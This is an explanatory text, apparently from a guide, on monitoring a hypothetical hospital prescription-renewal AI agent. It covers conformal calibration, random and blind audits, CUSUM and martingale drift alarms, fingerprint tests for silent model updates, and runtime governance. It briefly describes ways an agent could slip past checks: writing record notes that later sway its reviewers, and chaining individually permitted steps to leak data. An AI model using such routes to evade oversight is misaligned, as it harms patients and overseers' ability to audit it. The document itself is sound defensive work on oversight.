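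A correction fitted on one set of questions can fail on another, even when the corrected estimates still partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted their method to a very hard set of exam questions and got an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. When they fitted it to different multiple-choice questions and applied it to the same exam, the ECE was 0.50, although the AUC was still 0.64. The correction transferred well between two similar sets of factual questions.

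Smaller changes can also reduce accuracy and worsen calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a text classifier whose accuracy dropped from 68% to 50% when the input was in capital letters. The paper found that a correction fitted to ordinary text gave only 63% of the improvement a new one would have given. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that moving a correction from one language model to another can make calibration much worse.

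An agent's estimates of its own success seem to be particularly weak on local knowledge. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.20 on English trivia and 0.21 on the same kind of questions in Marathi, an Indian language. On questions about local matters in the Marathi-speaking region, the ECE was 0.42 and the AUC was 0.52. A hospital's own prescribing rules are also local knowledge, so a table of ratings and error rates from one hospital could be badly wrong at another. Each hospital should fit the correction on some of its own checked renewals, test it on others, and repeat this when the model or prompt changes.

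### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help when its instructions are unclear. For example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind built it to ask often enough to meet a chosen error rate, but no more than necessary.

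A language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To learn how far to trust these, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 example situations and computed, for each one,

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option).

They sorted the N scores from lowest to highest. For a chosen error rate ε, the cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. The robot acts if only one option is left and otherwise asks.

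With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter position to allow for an unlucky set of examples. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, the robot keeps both and asks. When it gives them 80% and 10%, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

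This is conformal prediction, the method behind the p-values used for checking inputs. It guarantees that the correct option is among those kept in at least 85% of new situations, even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the robot then asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases and chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. Even with help, it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing a plan but not carrying it out.

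The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, whereas the invented hospital's clinicians catch only 80% of errors. And the 15% applies to all situations, including those where the robot asks. In the worst case, if it asks in 67% of cases and every permitted failure falls in the other 33%, about 45% of the actions it takes alone would be wrong. A hospital needs a limit on errors among the renewals the agent releases itself. *CORA* (2026) applies a related method to agents that operate phones and targets the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out.

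### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

KnowNo's guarantee, like the one for the input check, holds only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. This assumption fails outside the validated conditions, where the hospital most needs the agent to ask.

Researchers have since found partial remedies. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new requests. It needs enough new requests to estimate how they differ from the calibration cases, but it doesn't need their correct answers. When the shift is severe, it may keep more options, which would make KnowNo ask more questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to predict which group a new case belongs to, so its guarantee depends on how good that classifier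 is. Neither would help much if the correct answer for a familiar request had changed, because the old calibration cases would have the wrong labels.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online conformal prediction, which keeps updating as it runs, to robots that learn from human corrections but receive feedback only some of the time. The extended method can adjust to new conditions, but only after some feedback has arrived.

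A change in how the agent works can also break the guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models that answered alone, then let them read other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the model's set of options included the correct one in 74% of cases, down from 90%. The questions hadn't changed, so reweighting the calibration cases would not have fixed the problem. If the invented hospital adds a second agent whose notes the first one reads, it should recalibrate the first.

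### Tightening and loosening a permission

The safest rule lets a low estimate send a renewal to a clinician but doesn't let a high one release a renewal that another check has stopped. Under this rule, an agent that is always confident leaves the hospital no worse protected than before. An agent that is too doubtful causes some unnecessary reviews, which the hospital can count. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should apply the threshold, because *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ substantially in when they hand a decision to a person.

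Loosening a permission when the agent's estimate is high would save reviews, but the resulting errors could cost more than the reviews saved. Suppose the invented agent gives a rating of 10 to half of the unfamiliar renewals, or 15 a day. If it gets 0.5% of those wrong, releasing them without review saves $45 a day. If it gets 2% wrong, releasing them costs $495 a day more than reviewing them. Showing that a true rate of 0.5% is below the limit would again take 22,900 checked cases, or more than four years at 15 a day.

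The case for using the rating is stronger if the highly rated renewals are much safer than the limit requires. If their true error rate is 0.25%, about 2,100 checked renewals would be enough, which would take 140 days, and the hospital would then save $135 a day. It could reasonably add "unfamiliar, but rated 10" to the applicability statement, for that model version and prompt only. Without checked outcomes for that group, a high rating shouldn't loosen the agent's permissions, especially as a patient's message or another agent's note could influence both the rating and the decision.

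## Collecting unbiased outcome data once the agent acts alone

In shadow mode, the invented hospital learned the right answer to almost every renewal, because clinicians handled them all and pharmacists checked the results. Once the agent handles familiar renewals alone, clinicians see only the 30 unfamiliar ones each day. The hospital then gets plenty of data on those 30, but almost none on the 170 that the agent handles.

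Waiting for patients to come to harm is a poor substitute, because many wrong renewals harm nobody and a patient who does fall ill may go to another hospital. The results also come late. If an adverse event can take 90 days to appear, the agent will have handled about 15,300 familiar renewals before the hospital has complete results for the first day. The most recent months will look safer than they were, because some of their adverse events haven't happened yet.

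Statisticians call the bias caused by missing checks verification bias. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace the idea to diagnostic tests, where the result can affect who gets a biopsy. If patients with a negative result rarely get a biopsy, doctors find few of the cases the test missed.

### When success looks like failure

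The agent's actions also change patients' outcomes. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

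The same could happen to the invented hospital's model of adverse drug events, which gave 800 patients a 5% risk and 200 patients a 30% risk. Suppose the agent sends those 200 to a clinician, who changes their medicines and prevents 70% of the expected events, so 18 of them are harmed instead of 60. The model's AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.56, even though the model has not changed and patients are safer.

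If the hospital then recalibrates the model to match these results, the model will give the 200 patients a risk of 9%. That is below the 10% threshold for renewing alone, so the agent stops sending them to a clinician, and 60 of them come to harm again.

A prediction can also make itself come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep ranking patients well after deployment even though using it harms some of them. A good AUC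 after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model is helping.

Having pharmacists judge the agent's decisions, as they did in shadow mode, avoids much of this problem because their judgment doesn't depend on whether the patient came to harm. But the agent can still influence the evidence if it writes "stable on current dose" in the record and a pharmacist or the agent later relies on that note. The hospital should label every entry the agent writes.

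### How much damage feedback can do

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated these effects using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In the first simulation, they split the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and pretended a hospital used it in the next. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if the warning had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

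The study measured each model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, at a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. A single retraining cut specificity by between 9% and 39%. In one example from an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), clinicians prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, yet specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. That means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. This drop may exaggerate the effect, because specificity varied a lot between periods. Averaged over all the rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48.

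Using one model can also make another less reliable. When a hospital had already used a model to prevent kidney injury, a new model for predicting death had 8% to 15% lower specificity, because some deaths that would have followed kidney injury were missing from its training data. When both models ran at the same time, acting on one prediction could change the patient's condition enough to make the other prediction out of date. This reduced the share of predictions that were both valid and correct by 1% to 28%.

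Neither removing patients whose care the old model had influenced nor flagging them for the new model fully restored performance. These results come from simulations of simple yes-or-no models. The real size of the effect depends on how often clinicians follow predictions and how well their treatments work, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that researchers recommend recording how and when predictions influence care, because most repairs depend on that information. Recording this is easier with an agent than with a clinician who glances at a score, because software can log each prediction the agent requests and what the agent does next. The hospital still has to record what clinicians do with the cases the agent refers to them.

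### Using only patients whose care didn't change

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies an easy way around the problem, which is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment. The model rated most of them as low-risk, so its AUC on this group would be misleading. But the hospital can compare predicted with observed risk among untreated patients who had the same prediction. This works if the decision to treat depended only on recorded information, or if unrecorded information biases the comparison by the same amount throughout monitoring.

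The method is weakest when clinicians trust the model too much. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect it because few such patients had gone untreated. The invented agent is an extreme case because it sends every patient above its threshold to a clinician, which may leave no untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

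Randomising treatment can, in principle, remove the bias in outcome data. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts which patients will need to return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could book an early follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. If the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities, it can correct for the imbalance between the two groups by dividing each patient's result by the probability of the option they received.

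A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but could be one of the slowest to detect other changes. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that group. The main advantage of randomisation is that the hospital doesn't have to assume it has recorded everything that influenced clinicians' decisions, an assumption no one can check from the data.

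### Random audits and how to weight them

Randomly choosing which renewals to audit is much easier to justify than randomly choosing treatments. Suppose that over 200 days, clinicians review every renewal that the input check flags as unfamiliar, and pharmacists audit a random tenth of the rest. Assume for now that both groups find every error in the renewals they see.

| | Renewals | Reviewed | Errors found | Chance of review | Estimated errors |
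|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 6,000 | 6,000 | 240 | 100% | 240 |
| Handled by the agent alone | 34,000 | 3,400 | 17 | 10% | 170 |
| Total | 40,000 | 9,400 | 257 | | 410 |

Dividing the 257 errors by the 9,400 reviewed renewals gives an error rate of 2.7%, which is far too high because the flagged cases make up 64% of the reviews but only 15% of the renewals. Dividing 257 by all 40,000 gives 0.64%, which is too low because it counts every unchecked renewal as correct. Each audited renewal stands for ten, so the 17 errors represent about 170. The correct estimate is 410/40,000, or about 1.0%, the same as before the agent began acting alone. In general,

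error rate = (1/N) × Σ (1 / probability of review),

where N is the number of renewals and the sum covers every error that reviewers found.

A hospital that used the 2.7% figure might withdraw a permission from an agent that hadn't changed. It should instead compare the 0.625% error limit with the error rate for renewals the agent handled alone, which is 17/3,400, or 0.5%. With only 17 errors, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 0.8%, so 200 days of audits aren't enough to establish that the true rate is below the limit. The hospital can combine the audit results with its validation results if nothing important has changed, and can use them in statistical alarms that look for a worsening trend.

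*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default for checking language-model agents when there is money for them, ahead of a panel of AI judges. Its method also uses a model's guess, m, at the chance that each case is an error. The estimate for one case is

m + (R / φ) × (Y − m),

where φ is the probability of an audit, R is 1 if the audit took place and 0 if not, and Y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average over all cases is unbiased even if the guesses are poor, provided that the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities in advance, draws the audits independently, and makes each guess without using that case's own result. Good guesses reduce the random variation. They would probably help the invented hospital only a little, since the agent's errors on familiar cases are rare and hard to predict.

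The random draw matters more than the formula. Software should make the draw after the agent has committed to an answer, so that nothing in the request reveals whether an audit will follow. If busy pharmacists skip the difficult cases, the weights will be wrong, so the hospital should record unfinished audits and complete them later. Every kind of renewal also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody audits.

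The hospital can give some renewals a higher chance of being audited than others. With the same 17 audits a day, it could check half of the familiar renewals for patients with poor kidney function and about 1 in 18 of the others. Over 200 days, it would check 1,700 renewals for the kidney patients instead of 340, but only 1,700 of the others instead of 3,060.

The audits cost $255 a day, half of the $510 that the hospital saves by letting the agent act alone. The net cost falls to $51 a day if pharmacists check each audited renewal before the patient takes the medicine, because this prevents some errors. Auditing 2% of renewals instead of 10% would also cost about $51 a day, even if the audits prevented no errors, but it would find only three or four errors in 200 days, and each would represent 50 errors in the estimate.

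### Reviewers who decide first

Auditors may defer to the agent, as clinicians may when they review its drafts, so the pharmacist should decide how to handle the request before the software reveals what the agent did. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used this design to check an AI system's labels on 19,405 research publications. A reviewer judged a sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The resulting correction, which was deliberately conservative, cut one of the automated counts by more than half.

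Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. If it took twice as long and cost $30 a case, auditing 17 renewals would cost $510 a day and use up the entire saving. The hospital could audit fewer cases, or accept the cost during the first few months and after major changes.

The outcome can also depend on the prediction. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model has labelled as high-risk, which makes the model look right. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to avoid such problems in a study of T-MACS, which estimates the risk of a heart attack in patients with chest pain. The experts who settled each diagnosis would not see the tool's inputs or its prediction. The hospitals would also initially give every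 patient two blood tests, three hours apart, whatever the tool predicted. T-MACS can rule out a heart problem in over 40% of patients after one test, so getting comparable outcomes meant temporarily giving up much of the tool's benefit. An easier equivalent for renewals would be to phone a random sample of patients two weeks later and ask everyone the same questions.

### A small group without the agent

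Audits show whether the agent's decisions were right, but not whether patients are better off because the hospital uses it. To find out, the hospital could randomly send 5% of familiar renewals, or 8.5 a day, to clinicians who work without the agent. The agent could still run silently on these cases, which would provide a blind comparison at little extra cost.

If clinicians working unaided get 1% of familiar renewals wrong, twice the agent's rate, each renewal they handle costs an extra $15 in errors and at least $15 in staff time, for a total of at least $255 a day. These renewals are also too few to detect modest differences in harm. Over 200 days there would be 1,700 of them, and if 2% led to an adverse event, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4% to 2.8%.

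Balcarcel and colleagues suggest cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign units, hospitals or teams to work with or without a model. These trials can measure the model's full effect on care, but they are expensive, sometimes unethical, and slow enough that patients and practice may change before the results are ready. They make more sense for a vendor with many customers than for one hospital. The invented hospital could reasonably keep a small comparison group for its adverse-event model, where feedback is the main worry, and rely on audits for the agent's own decisions.

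### Overrides and reversals

Some signs of trouble appear within days. A clinician may override the agent by changing its draft, or a pharmacist may reverse a renewal the agent already released. The hospital can record both with almost no extra work if staff choose a reason from a short list. The reasons let it avoid counting changes such as "patient changed pharmacy" as errors.

These signals depend on people noticing errors, and people's habits change. Feng and colleagues describe research on TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in which clinicians were more or less likely to engage with alerts depending on their earlier experience with the system. If staff come to trust the renewal agent, overrides could fall by half while its error rate stays the same.

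The audits can show how much the faster signals miss. If the audits suggest that the agent made 170 errors in the renewals it handled alone, and staff reversed 50 of those renewals because they were wrong, reversals reveal about 30% of errors. The hospital can then run extra audits as soon as reversals rise suddenly. A fall in reversals is ambiguous until the next audit results arrive, so it shouldn't lead to more autonomy for the agent.

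## Detecting drift over time

If the invented hospital audits 17 renewals a day, it should find two or three errors a month while the agent's error rate stays at 0.5%. Finding five in one month could mean the agent has got worse, or it could be chance. The hospital needs a rule for telling these apart and needs to know how long the rule takes to detect a change. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have followed some prediction models for ten years or more.

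### Three clinical models that went out of date

EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model, slowly lost its accuracy over ten years and ended up predicting almost three times the actual mortality. Hickey and colleagues (2013) found in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* that its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout that period, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the problem.

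*Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that among British patients in their seventies, the average risk the model predicted rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while actual mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Van Calster and colleagues cite one explanation, that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made surgeons more willing to accept higher-risk patients.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which hospital patients would suddenly lose kidney function. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but all overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest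 and neural network. Over the same period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 7.7% would have forecast about 124 injuries for every 100 that occurred.

The sepsis alert that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020 deteriorated over weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. Michigan turned the alert off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, following nurses' reports of too many alerts.

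A count of alerts would have been slow to reveal the problem. The 24 hospitals' daily alerts fell slightly, from 921 in the week of the first case to 911 a week later, because the hospitals were emptying. But the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11% over the same period, and reached 15% a week after that. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we don't know how many of the extra alerts were false. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, since many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infection.

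### Why calibration usually fails first

Discrimination depends only on the order of patients' risks, so a change that lowers everyone's risk, like the safer drugs in the invented hospital example, hardly moves the AUC. A change lowers the AUC only if it affects some patients more than others and so brings their risks closer together or reorders them. In Davis (2017), *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, overestimates grew as event rates fell. The kidney models diverged when the links between predictors and outcome changed.

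Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Each cell below gives the figures at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | Calibration slope (target 1) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the wards | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
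| B: sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: risk from CT and MRI scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

In systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUC had dropped by only 0.01. In system D, however, the AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the slope was still close enough to 1 that the difference could have been chance. A hospital should therefore monitor both the slope and the AUC.

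Drift can lead to worse decisions. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. With an alert threshold of 10%, using it on 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, meant one more missed case and seven more false alarms than if it had performed as well as it did in its own period. But some drift makes no difference to decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis without reducing the models' clinical usefulness. It makes sense to put the most sensitive alarm on whatever the permission depends on. For the invented hospital's adverse-event model, that is the rate of harm among patients with a predicted risk below 10%, because the agent renews their prescriptions on its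 own.

### Monitors that need no outcomes

Outcomes arrive late. In Kopanitsa's systems, the wait was shortest for transfers to intensive care (one to three days) and longest for confirmed diagnoses (up to eight weeks). Some monitors avoid the wait by using only information the hospital has on the day.

One option is to compare recent inputs with those from validation. The state of the data may matter more in this comparison than patients' ages and diagnoses. Across Kopanitsa's systems, measures of missing and late data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration slope, depending on which three systems the analysis covered, while measures of the patient population explained 5% to 7%. These are associations from four systems at one organisation, so the sizes may not carry over. The mechanism is still plausible. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*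 notes that even a routine update to a hospital's record software can change how it defines a variable, and the model then gives wrong predictions for patients who are no different from before. The invented hospital could track how often each field the agent reads is empty and how old its contents are. Like the input check, these measures can't detect when the right answer to a familiar request has changed.

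The rejection rate is easier to follow because it is a single number. The invented hospital's input check should send about 30 of 200 requests a day to clinicians, with chance alone moving the count between 20 and 40 on most days. A rise to 60 would stand out on the first day, while a rise to 36 would usually take about a week to show. Real requests vary more than this, partly by day of the week, so the hospital should compare similar days, such as Mondays with Mondays. A new kind of request won't raise the rejection rate if the check can't recognise it as unfamiliar.

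Alert overrides are a weak signal of drift. In the two systems where Kopanitsa could measure how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, the link between those rates and worsening calibration was small enough to be due to chance.

The hospital needs a different kind of test to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model, because checking the version identifier works only if the supplier updates it. The hospital can use a fingerprint test, sending the agent the same invented requests every night and comparing the answers with stored ones.

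Suppose there are 200 test requests, and about 2% of answers differ from the stored ones on an ordinary night because language models vary from run to run. The hospital would expect four differences a night, and would see 11 or more by chance only about once a year. If a new model gave different answers to 8% of the requests, the count would reach 11 on more than nine nights in ten. If it gave different answers to only 3%, the hospital might not detect the change for weeks. In the comparison of small open-weight models described earlier, new versions failed at least 5% of the programming problems that the old ones had solved, so a test like this would have a reasonable chance of detecting such an update.

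Difficult requests make the test more sensitive, because the agent's answers to them are the most likely to change. Knowing the correct answers also helps, because without them the test shows only that the model has changed, not whether it has become less accurate. Even then, the test can miss a fault that affects requests unlike the 200 in the test or appears only in long sessions. Anthropic's evaluations similarly missed the problems with Claude Code at first.

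### Calibration over a moving window

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can check the predictions themselves. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, recommend prequential testing, which means recording each prediction and scoring it once the outcome is known. They also explain how a model can already be out of date when it is released. If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, the predictions of a model built on those data will be right for the middle of the period but too low for the end.

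A common approach is to take the most recent patients, sort them by predicted risk into groups of equal size, and compare each group's average prediction with its observed event rate. As new outcomes come in, the oldest patients drop out of this window. A larger window makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance, but it takes longer to fill with patients from after the change. For example, the hypothetical adverse-event model predicts 100 events among 1,000 patients, and chance alone could move the observed number by about 18 either way. If safer drugs cut the number to 55, the fall is well outside that range. In a window of 250 patients, the model would predict 25 events, give or take 9, so a fall to 14 would only just stand out, but the window would fill with patients from after the change four times as fast.

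*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that predicted survival among COVID-19 patients in New York City, where treatments and patients were changing constantly. The system checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and revised the model whenever miscalibration passed a threshold. The revised models always did better than the originals.

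A fixed window requires a guess about how fast things will change. In 2020, Sharon Davis and colleagues published a system that adjusts the window itself. It updates a calibration curve slightly after each outcome, measures how far each prediction is from the curve, and repeatedly compares older distances with newer ones. If the newer distances are clearly larger, it raises an alarm and discards the older data. Most of the remaining data dates from after the change, so it is suitable for recalibration. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, reports that the system was highly accurate in various tests on simulated data.

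A model's performance has to be compared with its target as well as with its past performance, because comparing this year with last year can miss a model that was never right. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* tested EuroSCORE II at a Latin American heart centre 2,600 metres above sea level. Of 1,486 patients, 7.9% died, compared with a prediction of 3.1%. The model underestimated mortality in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend, so an alarm that checked only for change would probably not have gone off.

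Outcome data can also be misleading, because the definition of the outcome can change. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, differences in what US hospitals earned for treating sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis. Such a rise would make a model's calibration appear to change even if patients' true risks hadn't. Likewise, if the invented hospital's pharmacists adopted a stricter standard for renewals, the agent's measured error rate would rise even though the agent hadn't changed.

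### A cumulative-sum alarm

For a simple error rate, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) is usually a better alarm than a window. It is a running score that goes up with each error and down slightly with each correct case. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate and a rate it wants to detect, here 0.5% and 1.5%. Each step is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at the higher rate:

step after an error = ln(0.015 / 0.005) = +1.0986

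step after a correct case = ln(0.985 / 0.995) = −0.0101

new score = old score + step, or 0 if that is negative.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4. About 109 correct cases cancel out one error. If the score starts at 0, four errors within 43 reviewed cases set off the alarm, but four errors spread evenly over 500 cases do not.

If the true rate rises to 1.5%, the score goes up by an average of 0.015 × 1.0986 − 0.985 × 0.0101, or 0.00653 per case. At 0.5%, it would go down by an average of 0.00456 if it could go below 0. With a threshold h, a standard approximation gives

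cases until the alarm after a rise = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.00653

cases between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.00456.

With h = 4, these come to about 460 and 10,900. The approximation assumes the score stops exactly at 4, but each error adds 1.1, so the score usually jumps past the threshold. This makes both kinds of alarm rarer than the formulas predict. A calculation that allows for the jumps gives about 520 and 16,000.

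| | Approximation | Allowing for the jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed cases until the alarm | 460 | 520 |
| Days, with 17 audits a day | 27 | 31 |
| Days, with all 170 reviewed | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Reviewed cases between false alarms | 10,900 | 16,000 |
| Time between false alarms, with 17 audits a day | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Time between false alarms, with all 170 reviewed | 64 days | 94 days |

A rise to 1.5% would cost the hospital an extra $5,100 a day in wrong renewals. If it audits a tenth of the cases, that adds up to about $156,000 before the alarm. Reviewing every case would save about $140,000 of that but cost an extra $2,295 a day, at $15 a case. Unless the reviews also prevented errors, they would pay for themselves only if the agent deteriorated like this about every two months. It would be more sensible to audit a tenth of the cases in normal times and review all of them for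 a week or so after a warning from the rejection rate or the fingerprint test.

During full review, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every two or three months. Raising it to 6 reduces false alarms to about one every 17 months but lengthens the delay to about 4.5 days, by the same approximation.

The alarm is slow to detect rises smaller than the one it was designed for. When the true error rate is below about 0.91%, the score tends to fall. A rate of 0.8% is above the hospital's error limit of 0.625%, but the alarm would need more than 2,000 reviewed cases, or at least four months of audits, to detect it. The hospital could run a second cumulative sum designed for a smaller rise, though it would respond slowly.

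Changes in a small group are even harder to detect. If the agent's error rate for patients with poor kidney function doubled from 2% to 4%, the overall rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.7%. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models from 2013 to 2023, monitored and updated its models for the patient population as a whole because that is current practice. The invented hospital should keep a separate score for its kidney patients, with a threshold based on their higher starting error rate.

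### Conformal martingales

A cumulative sum works best when the hospital can specify the change it is worried about, but a conformal martingale doesn't require this. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the martingale as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

For each new case, the software computes a conformal p-value like those used for checking inputs, except that the score measures how wrong the prediction was. A small p-value means an unusually large error. As long as nothing has changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each case, multiplies it by

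1 + ε × (p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. It has to place the bet before it sees p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. In practice the software spreads its money over the three bets and shifts it towards whichever has been winning.

If the money grows a hundredfold, something has probably changed. If nothing has changed, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring continues. A cumulative sum has no such guarantee and will eventually give a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues also describe a version that responds faster but gives occasional false alarms. It adds up the winnings from every possible starting point, whereas a cumulative sum uses only the best one.

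WATCH's main contribution is that it ignores harmless changes. If more young patients arrive and the model predicts well for them, an ordinary martingale may still raise an alarm because the data look different. WATCH's main martingale gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so it raises an alarm only if the change in patients can't account for the errors. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the new patients are probably too unlike the old ones. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This distinction would be useful to the invented hospital, since new kinds of patient call for a stricter input check, while a changed relation means the agent may be wrong about familiar patients too.

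Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, among other data. When the chance of ever giving a false alarm was held at 1%, WATCH detected a harmful change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly. When occasional false alarms were allowed, WATCH took 102 cases and the best version of the earlier method took 111. An ordinary martingale found harmful changes as quickly as WATCH, so the weights in WATCH helped only by preventing unnecessary alarms. The survey records were real, but the researchers introduced the shifts, and a gradual change in a hospital could take longer to detect.

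The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data arrive. One is that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. An outbreak in which today's patients resemble yesterday's could break that assumption. Early versions of the paper left it out, and the researchers have since corrected the omission.

The cumulative sum is better than the martingale for tracking the renewal agent's own errors. Each renewal is either right or wrong, so a rise in errors from 0.5% to 1.5% would move the average p-value only from 0.500 to 0.495, leaving the martingale little to detect. The martingale suits the adverse-event model better, though a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than the spending figures in the survey.

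### Slow change that passes every check

An agent can also change a little at a time, so that no single step looks wrong. Suppose a rule lets the renewal agent adjust a dose by up to 10% from the previous prescription at each renewal. Eight increases of 10% would all pass, but together they would more than double the dose. The rule should instead compare the new dose with the last one a clinician chose.

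*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes a similar point about the steps within one task. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and to send email, but if it reads the database and then sends an email, it may be leaking data, which inspecting either step alone would not reveal. The paper proposes that software outside the agent judge each proposed action in light of everything the agent has done so far. It is a conceptual paper and has no experiments.

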